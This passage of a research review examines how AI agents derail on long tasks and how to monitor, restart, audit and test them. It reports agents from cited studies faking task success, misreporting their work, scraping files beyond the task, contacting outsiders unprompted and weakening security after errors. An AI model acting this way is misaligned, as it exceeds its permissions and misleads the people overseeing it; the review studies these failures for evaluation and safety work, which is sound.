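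Checking only for tool use would have missed B4, the model that kept apologising. B4 usually sent its apologies through the tool for submitting answers, which it called 60,000 times in 710 attempts, so it appeared to be working. A plain search for its stock apology found the problem.

The institute also had GPT-4.1 read messages one at a time and decide whether each contained a given statement, such as a claim that the task was impossible. This was more reliable than having it read a whole transcript. In ten exercises that no model solved, three of the models asked for help, gave instructions to the user or called the task impossible in 20–60% of their messages. Another used emotional or idiomatic language in about 30% of its messages. These percentages are rough because the institute only spot-checked the results. Checking 90 transcripts for one statement cost around £30.

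Each developer's newest model solved the most exercises and almost never triggered these checks. This is some evidence against the idea that stronger models melt down more, though the models date from May 2025 or earlier and the checks did not measure entropy.

In *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026) tried to explain failures as well as find them. Their benchmark, HORIZON, makes tasks longer by adding steps or by joining several tasks together. They collected more than 3,100 runs by GPT-5 and Claude 4 models on websites, operating systems, databases and simulated robots. A model judge then assigned each failure to one or more of seven categories: problems with the environment, misread instructions, false assumptions, bad plans, ignored constraints, accumulated errors and lost memory.

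The categories describe why a run failed rather than what the agent did afterwards, so none of them covers off-task text. The vending-machine agent's emails to the FBI would probably count as a false assumption followed by accumulated errors. In a case from another study, two agents relayed messages to each other indefinitely. Wang and colleagues classify this as a planning error because neither agent had a rule for stopping.

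To test the judge, they measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (*observed agreement* − *chance agreement*) / (1 − *chance agreement*)

Two experts who labelled the same 40 failures agreed with a kappa of 0.61, and the judge and one human agreed with a kappa of 0.84 on 40 failures. If chance agreement were 30%, for example, the two experts would have agreed on about 73% of labels, and the judge and the human on about 89%.

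The judge model agreed with a person more than two people agreed with each other. Wang and colleagues calibrated the judge during development, so it may have picked up one annotator's way of applying the categories. With only 40 runs, some of the difference could also be chance. The high kappa means that the judge applies the categories much as that person does, which is useful, but it doesn't show that the person identified the real cause.

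### Stopping a run early

Once a monitor detects a failing run, the cheapest response is to end it. This doesn't recover the work, but it saves money that could pay for another attempt.

In *StopLoss*, Liang, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained small language models as monitors, using finished coding runs with known outcomes. At the fifth tool call and every third call after that, the monitor reads the last three actions and their results and estimates the chance that the run will fail. They then replayed other finished runs to see which ones the monitor would have stopped.

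| Agent on SWE-bench Verified | Monitor | Successful runs kept | Failing runs stopped | Change in cost per solved task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | StopLoss | 99.0% | 5.0% | −4.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | GPT-5.6 Sol | 91.8% | 20.2% | +116.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | StopLoss | 100% | 0% | +0.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Opus 5 | 95.7% | 32.3% | +34.7% |

Claude Opus 5 was the best at predicting failure, but paying it to read the runs cost more than stopping them saved. StopLoss was cheap partly because it rarely stopped a run. On part of SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark, StopLoss cut GPT-5.6 Luna's cost per solved task by 24% but stopped about 40 of the 144 runs that would have succeeded. Someone who needs a particular problem solved might not accept that tradeoff.

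The monitor predicted failure better than chance at the fifth tool call, which fits the idea that some runs go wrong long before they end. But it may only have detected hard tasks. Comparing successful and failed runs of the same task would help separate these explanations. The training labels also recorded only whether a run passed, so most of the failures were probably due to faulty code rather than derailment.

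*Doomed from the Start* (2026) predicts failure from the model's internal activity. Monitors that used only the agent's behaviour consistently did worse, and adding behaviour to the internal signal didn't improve the predictions. Signs of failure may therefore exist inside a model before they show in its actions, but using them requires access to the model's internals.

A fixed step limit needs no monitor. *Agent Meltdowns* (2026), which uses "meltdown" for harmful behaviour after an error in the agent's environment, found that runs with meltdowns were longer than those without. In a preliminary analysis, however, step limits that prevented meltdowns made the agents much less useful, because agents also need extra steps to work around errors.

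### Notes and summaries

Other remedies let the agent continue but change its context. The second scaffold in Khanal and colleagues' study gave agents a tool for saving notes and put all the notes in the system prompt on every turn. None of the ten models did better on long tasks with this scaffold. Khanal and colleagues count six as worse and four as unchanged, though some of the differences are small enough to be chance. Kimi K2.5 and Mistral 24B lost the most.

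Notes should have helped if the agents failed mainly because they forgot things. But a run lasted at most 50 or 70 steps (the paper gives both limits), so the agents probably still had most of their history in context and the notes only repeated it. Resending the notes on every turn also used up part of each run's budget of 120,000 input tokens. The result is a good reason not to add a notepad by default, but it is weak evidence about runs of thousands of messages, in which the scaffold has to delete old history.

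An agent can also fail to use information that is still in its context. In *Beyond the Leaderboard*, web agents succeeded in 40–50% of short tasks but in under 10% when the same tasks came after a long history, even though the context still contained everything they needed. They mostly lost track of the objective and fell into loops. HORIZON has separate categories for constraints that have dropped out of the context and constraints that are still there but ignored. A larger memory could help when a constraint is missing, but the agent may need a reminder of one it is ignoring.

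The scaffold in *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* provides such a reminder by giving the agent its current plan before every turn. It replaces the old copy each time, so outdated plans don't accumulate the way notes can.

Summarising the history has also had mixed results. If an agent summarises its situation as "the business has closed", the summary removes the despairing text from its context but keeps the mistaken belief. Shortening the history did not consistently help in the experiments by Mittal and by Rakhsha and colleagues, although it should have if length alone caused the failures.

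### Going back to a checkpoint

Restarting from an earlier point removes both the bad text and the mistake, if the scaffold goes back far enough. *AgentRewind* (2026) describes a scaffold that restores the agent's context and environment together, then gives the agent a record of its earlier attempts. Restoring only the context could leave half-finished edits in the environment with no record of them in the agent's context.

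The hard part of rolling back a run is choosing how far to go. *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (2026) warns that a checkpoint with the same obstacle in it will lead to the same failure, and its scaffold counts how often each checkpoint has already led to failure. In Vending-Bench, returning the agent to the day before it wrote to the FBI would probably not have helped, because it already believed that its business had closed. The *Rollback* scaffold also schedules reviews itself, since an agent can ask to go back only if it has noticed that something is wrong.

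To compare recoveries fairly, *SecondChance* (2026) saves a run just after an error and starts every attempt from a fresh copy of that state. A simulated user responds to what the agent does next instead of repeating the replies from the saved run.

Khanal and colleagues propose a milder restart, in which an entropy alarm makes the scaffold save the verified progress and continue in a fresh context. They did not test this. They also recommend splitting long tasks into short ones, and estimate that this would raise DeepSeek V3's success on very long tasks from 79.8% towards its 92.9% on short ones. However, all the parts have to succeed. With four parts, the chance is:

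0.929⁴ = 74.5%

This is lower than before. Splitting helps if the scaffold can recognise a failed part and try it again. With one retry for each part, perfect detection and independent attempts, the chance becomes:

(1 − 0.071²)⁴ = 98%

The benefit comes from checking each part and retrying it, and the checks have to be reliable.

Checkpoints could also help find the cause of a derailment. Researchers could restore only the agent's context in some trials and only its files in others. If restoring the context alone got the agent back on track, the earlier text was probably the cause. Outside a simulation, restoring a checkpoint cannot undo actions such as sending an email.

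### Auditing the state of the task

Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *LongHorizon-Harness*, tested a scaffold that checks each part of the work before moving on. It divides the job among three roles. The manager keeps a record of requirements, files and known facts, and sets one subtask at a time, but it can't use the computer. The executor does the subtask in a fresh context, and the scaffold discards its history after each round. The auditor inspects the result without changing it, and the manager marks work complete only if the auditor has confirmed it.

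| Test | Model | Ordinary scaffold | Audited task state |
|---|---|---|---|
| WeaveBench, 114 tasks on a desktop and command line | Qwen 3.7-Plus | 51.8% | 80.7% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1, command-line tasks | Qwen 3.7-Plus | 69.7% | 77.2% |
| OSWorld 2.0, 108 long desktop tasks | Qwen 3.7-Plus | 2.8% | 8.3% |
| OSWorld 2.0, 34 of those tasks | Claude Opus 4.7 | 20.6% | 35.3% |

The study's closest match to derailment was a WeaveBench run with the ordinary scaffold. The agent recognised that a dialog box in the network tool Wireshark wasn't responding, but still kept returning to it for more than 400 steps. With the audited scaffold, the manager recorded the failed attempt and the evidence that was still missing, and later executors collected that evidence. The score rose from 0.59 to 0.92.

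The auditor also catches false claims of success. In another task, an agent made a document's headings look right without following the required procedure, and it scored zero. With the audited scaffold, the agent followed the procedure, the auditor checked all 15 headings, and the agent scored 0.89.

The effect on token use varies a lot. Qwen used 2.3 times as many tokens on WeaveBench but 24% fewer on Terminal-Bench. On 17 game tasks, Claude did better with about a third fewer tokens, while Qwen needed more than three times as many. A weaker executor fails more audits and repeats more work.

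Ma and his co-authors work at Alibaba, which makes the Qwen models, so an independent test would be useful. The OSWorld comparison also mixes several changes, because the baseline agent took single actions on the screen while the new scaffold could also use the command line. The WeaveBench and Terminal-Bench comparisons are fairer because both conditions used the same model and underlying coding tool.

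The gains fit the view that an agent's accumulated mistakes cause much of the failure, because the scaffold discards the executor's history and keeps only what the auditor has checked. They would also fit a simpler explanation, that extra attempts and a second opinion improve almost any work. Ma and colleagues did not separate these explanations in their main experiments. One way to do so is to run the same tasks with fresh contexts but no auditor, and then with an auditor but one continuous context.

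## Designing tests for brittleness in agents

A monitor can react to a derailment only after it has started. To find out beforehand whether an unusual input will derail an agent, testers have to give it such inputs deliberately and compare the results with ordinary runs. Standard benchmarks rarely do this. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) points out that most benchmarks report one accuracy figure from a single run in a fixed environment.

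### One task in four formats

Suppose an agent has to restart four services on a server. Each service must start after the ones it calls, so the agent needs to know which calls which. Here is that information as plain text, a table, an ASCII diagram and a Base64 string:

```
web calls api. api calls cache and db.

caller | called
web    | api
api    | cache
api    | db

web ---> api ---> cache
          |
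          +-----> db

d2ViIGNhbGxzIGFwaS4gYXBpIGNhbGxzIGNhY2hlIGFuZCBkYi4=
```

A correct run starts `cache` and `db` in either order, then `api`, then `web`, and a script can check this from the server's log. The agent should nearly always succeed with the plain text, or its ordinary failures will hide the effect of the format. The checking script also has to be correct. Rabanser and colleagues used only 26 of the 50 airline tasks in τ-bench because earlier researchers had found errors in the other 24.

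The diagram needs a note explaining that an arrow means "calls". Without it, an agent could reasonably take the arrow from `web` to `api` to mean that `web` starts first. It would then fail because it lacked information, not because of the layout.

The evaluator puts each version in the user's message, a file or the output of a tool. A model may treat text from a user differently from text from a tool, and an agent may search a file without reading all of it. Each version also appears near the start of a run or after a long stretch of other work.

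Four formats, three places and two times make 24 versions, or 48 with two scaffolds. At 60 runs each, the 48 versions require 2,880 runs. In *Agent Meltdowns*, a run with GPT-5 cost about $0.45 on average, so the whole test would cost about $1,300 at that rate. Those tasks were short, though, and runs with a late input would cost more.

The evaluator can use fewer runs by trying every version a few times and then concentrating on the ones that look bad. The evaluator should judge those only on new runs, since the version with the worst of 48 results will usually look worse than it is.

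### Controls and scores

The Base64 string has 52 characters to the plain text's 38 and probably takes several times as many tokens. To check whether length alone matters, the evaluator can pad the plain text with ordinary sentences until the token counts match. A repeated character would make poor padding, because long repetition can derail a model.

Another control tests whether the model can extract the information from the diagram at all. In a separate call with no task attached, the evaluator shows the model the diagram and asks what `api` calls. If the model answers incorrectly, the agent's failures with the diagram probably come from misreading it.

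The most useful control for derailment is to give the agent both the strange version of an input and the plain text. The agent can then read everything it needs, so if it still does worse than with the plain text alone, the strange text must be interfering with its work.

The evaluator should score task success, lost steps, off-task text and recovery separately. These invented results, for 60 runs of each version, show why:

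| Version | Runs that succeeded | Median extra steps | Runs that derailed into off-task text | Derailed runs that recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 59 | 0 | 0 | – |
| Table | 59 | 0 | 0 | – |
| ASCII diagram | 41 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Base64 | 52 | 2 | 6 | 2 |
| Base64 with plain text | 55 | 1 | 5 | 1 |

The agent succeeded less often with the diagram than with the Base64 string, but it nearly always kept working on the task and failed because it misread the diagram. The Base64 string derailed the agent about as often when it didn't need to decode anything as when it did. A developer could fix the diagram problem by supplying a table, but for the Base64 problem they would need to keep such strings away from the agent or find out why they derail it.

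The recovery column has too few cases to give a reliable estimate. Restarting each derailed run many times from a saved state, as *SecondChance* does, would give a better one.

A median can also hide the runs that matter most. *AgentPerturb* (Xu, Han and colleagues, 2026) altered the information given to an agent based on Tencent's Hunyuan-3-High model. The runs that still succeeded used 73% more tokens on average, but the median hardly changed. The increase came from a few runs that used far more tokens, some of which resembled loops. It is therefore worth reporting the longest runs as well as the typical one.

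### What tests of format have found

Early chat models could be very sensitive to formatting. *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design* (Sclar, Choi and colleagues, 2023) found that changing only the formatting of prompts with a few worked examples could shift LLaMA-2-13B's accuracy by as much as 76 percentage points. A format that suited one model often did not suit another, so comparing models in a single format could be misleading.

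*Structured Context Engineering for File-Native Agentic Systems* (McMillan, 2026) is the closest existing study to the test above. McMillan had 11 models write database queries, describing the same database to them in YAML, Markdown, JSON and a compact notation called TOON. The models received the description either in the prompt or in files they had to search.

Average accuracy with files ranged only from 72% to 75% across the formats, a difference small enough to be chance. Some models varied much more. Llama 4 Maverick got 71% right with Markdown and 51% with JSON, and Claude Haiku 4.5 got 84% with YAML and 72% with Markdown. McMillan writes in the summary that models from the leading labs varied by at most 5.4 points, but that figure excludes Haiku. Each combination of model, format and placement was tested on roughly 100 questions, with each question run once, so the exact gaps are uncertain.

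Where the description appeared greatly affected some models' scores. Qwen3-32B scored 71% with the description in its prompt and 49% when it had to search files. McMillan suggests that some open models had less training in using tools, so the gap may reflect trouble with searching more than trouble with reading.

The unfamiliar notation also made agents take more steps. TOON files were about 25% smaller than YAML files, but agents used 38% more tokens with them on average. In the worst case, Haiku searched a TOON file 16 times for something it found in three searches of a YAML file. Haiku kept trying search patterns that would have worked in other formats. Scoring only the final query would not have revealed this extra work, which is a mild version of the fixation on decoding that an ASCII diagram might cause.

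In *Notation Matters*, Kutschka and Geiger (2026) varied the format an agent reads separately from the format it has to write. They tested five configurations of open models on four benchmarks. When Mistral-Small-24B read tool descriptions in TOON, its accuracy fell from 89% to 53% on part of one benchmark but rose by 13 points on another benchmark. Testing a format on one task is therefore not enough to establish that it is safe.

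When an agent wrote a tool call in an unfamiliar compact format and the software could not read it, the agent had to reason and try again. In longer tasks, these retries could use more tokens than the format saved.

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, on customer service and general research tasks. Changing the names, date formats and response formats that the tools used did most models little harm, even though renaming a field often breaks an ordinary program. Rewording the user's instructions harmed many of the models more, and the size of the effect varied widely between them.

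Their robustness score divides average accuracy after the change by average accuracy before it, capped at 1. An agent that solves 20 of 26 tasks both before and after the change scores 1, even if it solves different tasks each time. Comparing the results task by task would reveal the difference.

Xu and colleagues made such task-by-task comparisons, though they changed what the information said and not just its format. They altered the user's request, the written procedures, the earlier context or the tool descriptions by removing details, adding irrelevant ones or inserting errors. Ten models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, each attempted 25 tasks from both of two benchmarks. The models lost an average of 22% of their original score on office work and 26% on tasks across a range of software.

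A model's original score was a poor predictor of how much it would lose when its input was changed. Hunyuan-3-High and Qwen3.8-Max both started at 64% on the office tasks, but Hunyuan-3-High lost about a sixth of its score and Qwen3.8-Max lost more than two-fifths. Changes made in the same place, such as the user's message, tended to affect more of the same tasks than changes of the same kind made in different places. This supports testing changes to the user's message, files and tool output separately.

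Among changes to tools, a false description did Hunyuan-3-High the most harm, lowering its success rate by 21 percentage points, compared with about 5 for adding a fake tool or removing a real one. Unlike a missing tool, a false description produces no error that the agent can react to. Xu and colleagues also read 30 failed runs by DeepSeek-V4-Flash on tasks it had completed with the original information. In 27, the agent never remarked that anything might be wrong. They ran each version once, so some of those 30 runs might have failed without the change.

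The agent studies mostly used tidy, machine-readable formats, and the effects were moderate on average but large for particular models. None put an ASCII drawing or a Base64 string in the middle of a long run, so they don't show whether either would derail an agent.

### How many runs are enough

In the invented results, the agent derailed in 5 of 60 runs when given the Base64 string with plain text, and in none when given the plain text alone. If the two versions were equally risky, a gap at least this large would appear about 6% of the time. Across dozens of comparisons, the evaluator should expect a few gaps like this by chance, and should therefore decide in advance which comparisons matter most.

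A version with no failures is also less reassuring than it looks. If an agent fails at a rate *r* and its runs are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* runs is:

(1 − *r*)ⁿ

Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that is still compatible with a clean result at 95% confidence:

*r* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

If an agent completes 60 test runs without derailing, the 95% upper confidence bound on its derailment rate is 4.9%. The approximation 3/*n*, where *n* is the number of runs, gives 5%. A company that used the agent 1,000 times a day could therefore still have about 50 derailments a day.

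The same formula, turned round, gives the number of runs needed to see a failure at least once.

| True failure rate | Runs for an 80% chance of seeing it | Runs for a 95% chance of seeing it |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 16 | 29 |
| 5% | 32 | 59 |
| 1% | 161 | 299 |
| 0.1% | 1,609 | 2,995 |

Seeing a failure once doesn't show what caused it. An evaluator would need roughly 770 runs of each format to have an 80% chance of telling one that derails 3% of runs from one that derails 1%.

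Published studies use far fewer runs per condition. Rabanser and colleagues ran each task five times, which gives a 5% chance of seeing a failure that affects 1% of runs on that task. They could still measure averages over many tasks quite well, but a clean result for a particular task or format doesn't prove that it is safe.

Repeating one prompt can miss failures that other prompts would trigger. Suppose 2% of users' prompts always derail an agent and the rest never do. An evaluator who picks one prompt at random and runs it 300 times has a 98% chance of seeing no failures. Running 300 randomly chosen prompts once each gives a 99.8% chance of seeing at least one.

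Real cases fall somewhere in between, and a standard formula from survey statistics gives a rough idea of what the repeats are worth:

*effective number of runs* = *n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)ρ)

Here *n* is the total number of runs, *m* is the number of runs per prompt, and ρ measures how alike runs of the same prompt are. ρ is 0 if they are no more alike than runs of different prompts, and 1 if they always have the same outcome. With 10 prompts, 30 runs of each and ρ = 0.5, the 300 runs give about as much information as 19 independent ones. If none of them failed, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 14%, compared with 1% for 300 independent runs.

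Repeated runs are still useful for measuring how often a known trigger derails an agent. In most of its scenarios, *Agent Meltdowns* used three wordings of each request and ran each wording six times. Rabanser and colleagues had GPT-4o write five rewordings of each task.

Rewordings by a language model probably won't include the strangest inputs, like three dashes or half of a settings file, because a model asked to reword a request will write another sensible one. Evaluators need a separate supply of odd inputs, such as stray dividers, truncated files and real messages that users sent by mistake. Claude Opus 5 usually handled two dashes well and three badly, so the set should also include slight variations of any input that causes trouble.

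### Reaching the late part of a run

To test an input that comes late in a run, evaluators can save one run just before that point and continue several copies of it, each with a different version of the input. This avoids much of the repeated work of starting from scratch for every version.

Suppose a run lasts 200 steps and the strange input arrives after step 150. Testing four formats of that input 60 times each from the beginning takes 48,000 steps. An evaluator could instead save ten runs at step 150 and continue each one six times with each format. That takes 1,500 steps for the saved runs and 12,000 for the branches, 72% fewer in total.

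The saving in tokens is smaller, because late steps are the expensive ones. If the model rereads its whole history at every step and the history grows evenly, the last 50 of 200 steps account for this share of the tokens:

1 − (150/200)² = 44%

Branching would then save about 54% of the tokens, but a smaller share of the cost if the service already charges less for text it has recently processed.

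METR used a simple form of branching in its 2024 report on GPT-4o. It took ten failed runs in which the agent had suddenly jumped to an unsupported conclusion, and rewound the environment to that point. It then sampled new actions until one avoided this mistake, and let the run continue. If the agent made the same kind of mistake again, METR repeated the process. Four of the ten runs then succeeded.

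Removing one odd failure gave the agent time to reach another. In half of the runs that still failed, it got stuck repeating the same action, or slight variations of it, until it ran out of tokens.

The experiment had no control group. An agent that gets a second chance may succeed because its next attempt happens to be better. METR could have checked for this by continuing the same ten runs from the same points with whatever action the model produced first.

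Branching also misses some of what happens in a long run. Only runs that reached step 150 can be branched there, so the sample excludes any that derailed or ended earlier. Evaluators should report how many were excluded. A strange input at step 10 might also cause trouble only at step 150, through a mistaken note or summary. Evaluators can't detect this from copies that start at step 150, so they also need at least a few complete runs.

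Branches of the same run share a history and may fail for the same reason. In the example above, each format has 60 branches from ten histories. If the correlation between outcomes of branches with the same history is ρ = 0.5, the 60 branches give about as much information as 17 independent runs. Using more saved runs with fewer branches each would give better evidence but cost somewhat more.

The saved history should come from the same model and scaffold that the evaluator is testing. Otherwise the test partly measures how the model reacts to another model's history, which can make an agent drift from its goal. The evaluator also has to restore everything the agent can observe. If the agent's files go back to step 150 but the clock or an outside website doesn't, the agent may react to the mismatch.

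### Testing with two scaffolds

An evaluator should test the agent both with the scaffold its users will have and with a bare one that has only a short system prompt, a few tools and a basic loop. Testing with the users' scaffold shows what they are likely to see. Testing with the bare one can reveal a weakness that the full scaffold hides, which could return if a developer shortens the prompt. For example, Claude Opus 5 had a habit of responding to dashes by writing documents, but a one-line description of a chat hid it.

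Studies disagree about how much scaffolds matter. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.5 solved 45.9% of SWE-bench Pro with a standard scaffold and 55.4% with Claude Code. In *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026), GPT-4o's success on 15 retail tasks ranged from 40% to 67% across four scaffolds. That gap is only four tasks, and each scaffold had one attempt per task, so chance could explain much of it.

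*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) found a much smaller effect from the scaffold. The choice between three scaffolds explained only 0.3% of the variation in whether runs succeeded, compared with 2.7% for the choice of model and 32% for the task. Two of the models had about the same success rate with each scaffold, but the third, Inkling, did 5.8 to 7.5 points worse with one scaffold than with the others.

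A small share of the variation can still include a difference that matters. If two equally tested scaffolds have an average success rate of 50%, the share that the scaffold explains is:

(*gap* / 2)² / 0.25

A gap of 5.5 percentage points explains only 0.3% of the variance. If one scaffold derailed an extra 2% of runs, it would explain 0.04%, and this kind of analysis would almost certainly miss the effect.

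A model can also have similar success rates with two scaffolds but fail differently with each. One set of tasks in *From Evidence to Action* (2026) tested whether agents act at the right time. With the ZCode scaffold, a GLM model acted too early in 66% of attempts and failed to act in 1%. With the Inspect scaffold, it acted too early in 29% and failed to act in 37%. Its overall failure rate hardly changed, but the difference would matter a lot to a company that loses money when an agent does nothing.

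*Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) recommends testing in several scaffolds when judging a model, and treating the scaffold as part of the system when judging a product. Brittleness tests need both approaches, because a failure in the deployed scaffold is a problem for users whatever its cause, and a failure that appears in several scaffolds is more likely to come from the model.

A scaffold can also cause failures that have nothing to do with the agent. In *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, two scaffolds gave agents a different version of the program Node from the one the grader used, which crashed the grader in 13 attempts. Evaluators should read the failed runs to find such cases, then fix the setup and repeat those runs.

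### Harmless errors that lead to harm

*Agent Meltdowns* tests agents with ordinary errors instead of strange text, and counts an unsafe reaction to an error as a meltdown. Most of these meltdowns are not derailments, because the agent is usually still trying to complete its task. An agent that wrote a poem after failing to find a file would have derailed, but this would not count as a meltdown because it is not unsafe.

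The study used seven errors, including missing files, denied permission, a web page that no longer exists and a site that limits the number of requests. It ran four scaffolds and eight models from OpenAI, Google and xAI, including GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Flash and Grok 4.20. For comparison, agents also did the same tasks without the errors. The researchers sorted what went wrong into 13 behaviours of five types:

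| Type of meltdown | What the agent does |
|---|---|
| Scope overreach | Searches or scrapes files and sites outside the task |
| Misleading reporting | Makes false or unsupported claims about its work |
| Unauthorised outreach | Contacts other people without permission |
| Boundary subversion | Bypasses or weakens security, or tells the user to do something unsafe |
| Unauthorised access and disclosure | Opens or reveals protected or private information |

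Of the 1,920 runs with an error, 1,244 (65%) included at least one behaviour of medium or high severity. The agents reported only half of these behaviours to the user. A language model classified the behaviours, and on a sample of 260 it agreed with experts on the category 96.5% of the time and on the severity 89% of the time.

In one run, the user asked for a text file on a researcher's website, but the page was missing. The agent guessed other addresses, found the researcher's GitHub account and read every text file there. One file contained a well-known set of AI safety test questions, including requests for help with a bioweapon. OpenAI blocked the account the agent was using, and campus security eventually became involved.

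The 65% average depends heavily on how often each error appears in the test, so it is not a general rate for agents that run into errors. The missing web page accounted for over half of the GPT-5 runs with an error. Two other errors, a missing software package and an incomplete web page, led to only ten medium- or high-severity behaviours in 144 GPT-5 runs.

The results also show that a single safety score would hide how much a scaffold can affect a particular kind of failure. Each scaffold ran GPT-5 on the missing web page 120 times. The researchers counted 80 false or unsupported claims with OpenAI's Codex and no more than two with any other scaffold. But Codex had the second-fewest cases of web reconnaissance, after Claw Code, which had none.

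Evaluators can reuse this design to test for derailment. The study's software for producing errors is public and works with different scaffolds. The runs without errors show how long each task normally takes, and runs with an error took two to three times as many steps on average. In these tests, the right response to a missing file is often to stop and report it, so an agent shouldn't get credit for continuing to try. Evaluators would also need to add scores for off-task text and recovery, because a list of unsafe behaviours doesn't cover them.

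### Repairing a failure or counting it

Evaluators disagree about what to do when an agent fails for a silly reason. For its report on GPT-4o, METR had people identify the most important mistake in each of 152 failed runs. It judged that 68 of these mistakes (45%) reflected real limits of the model's ability and 78 (51%) were "spurious", meaning that more training or a better scaffold could probably fix them without being tailored to the task. The other six seemed to need a task-specific fix.

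Some of METR's examples were clear derailments. In one long run, the agent was supposed to repair a physics simulation but began to write strings of words such as "ensuring", "validated" and "harmonized", then submitted an empty answer. METR noticed that such text appeared more often in longer runs and did not always stop the agent from completing its task. Another agent had to recover a word from its coded form. It wrote one program to search for the word, then submitted "fence" without having found anything.

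Whether to count these failures depends on what the evaluation is for. An evaluation of an agent's reliability should count them all, because even an easily fixed fault can stop a user's simulation from running. If the developer fixes the fault, the evaluator can run the test again. The count should exclude failures caused by the test itself, such as those from a crashed grader.

A tester who wants to know what a model could do should try to fix the problems that derail it. This matters most in tests for dangerous abilities. Suppose a model can break into a protected computer, but during the test it fills its tool calls with blank space and the scaffold crashes, as happened with a model in one of METR's ordinary tasks. The low score would suggest the model is safe to release, but after release an attacker could get around the problem with a few lines of code.

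A real test can come close to this. The model B4 kept apologising in the UK AI Security Institute's cybersecurity exercises, so its score is little evidence of its skill. It might have failed even if it had tried, but the evaluator has to get it to try before drawing any conclusion.

METR's *autonomy evals guide* recommends correcting easily fixable failures during the test, so that evaluators are less likely to miss abilities that others could bring out, though it notes that this can take a lot of work. The repairs can also make a model look more capable than it is if the person making them knows the solution and nudges the agent towards it. To limit this, the evaluator should write down which failures qualify for repair before seeing the results, and fix them without adding hints.

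METR's 51% is a judgement about what seems fixable, not a count of successful repairs. METR repaired ten runs, all from tasks where it expected such failures, and six of those runs still failed. Removing an easily fixed mistake doesn't guarantee success, because the agent may then reach a real limit in its abilities.

Reporting both measured reliability and possible ability makes the uncertainty clear. Suppose an agent succeeds in 30 of 100 runs, and 36 of its 70 failures look spurious. Its measured reliability is 30%, but its ability could be as high as 66% if all 36 would have succeeded after repair. Repairing a random sample of the 36 would narrow the range. If 40% of the repaired runs succeeded, the estimate would be about 44%, though it would still depend on how well the evaluator made the repairs.
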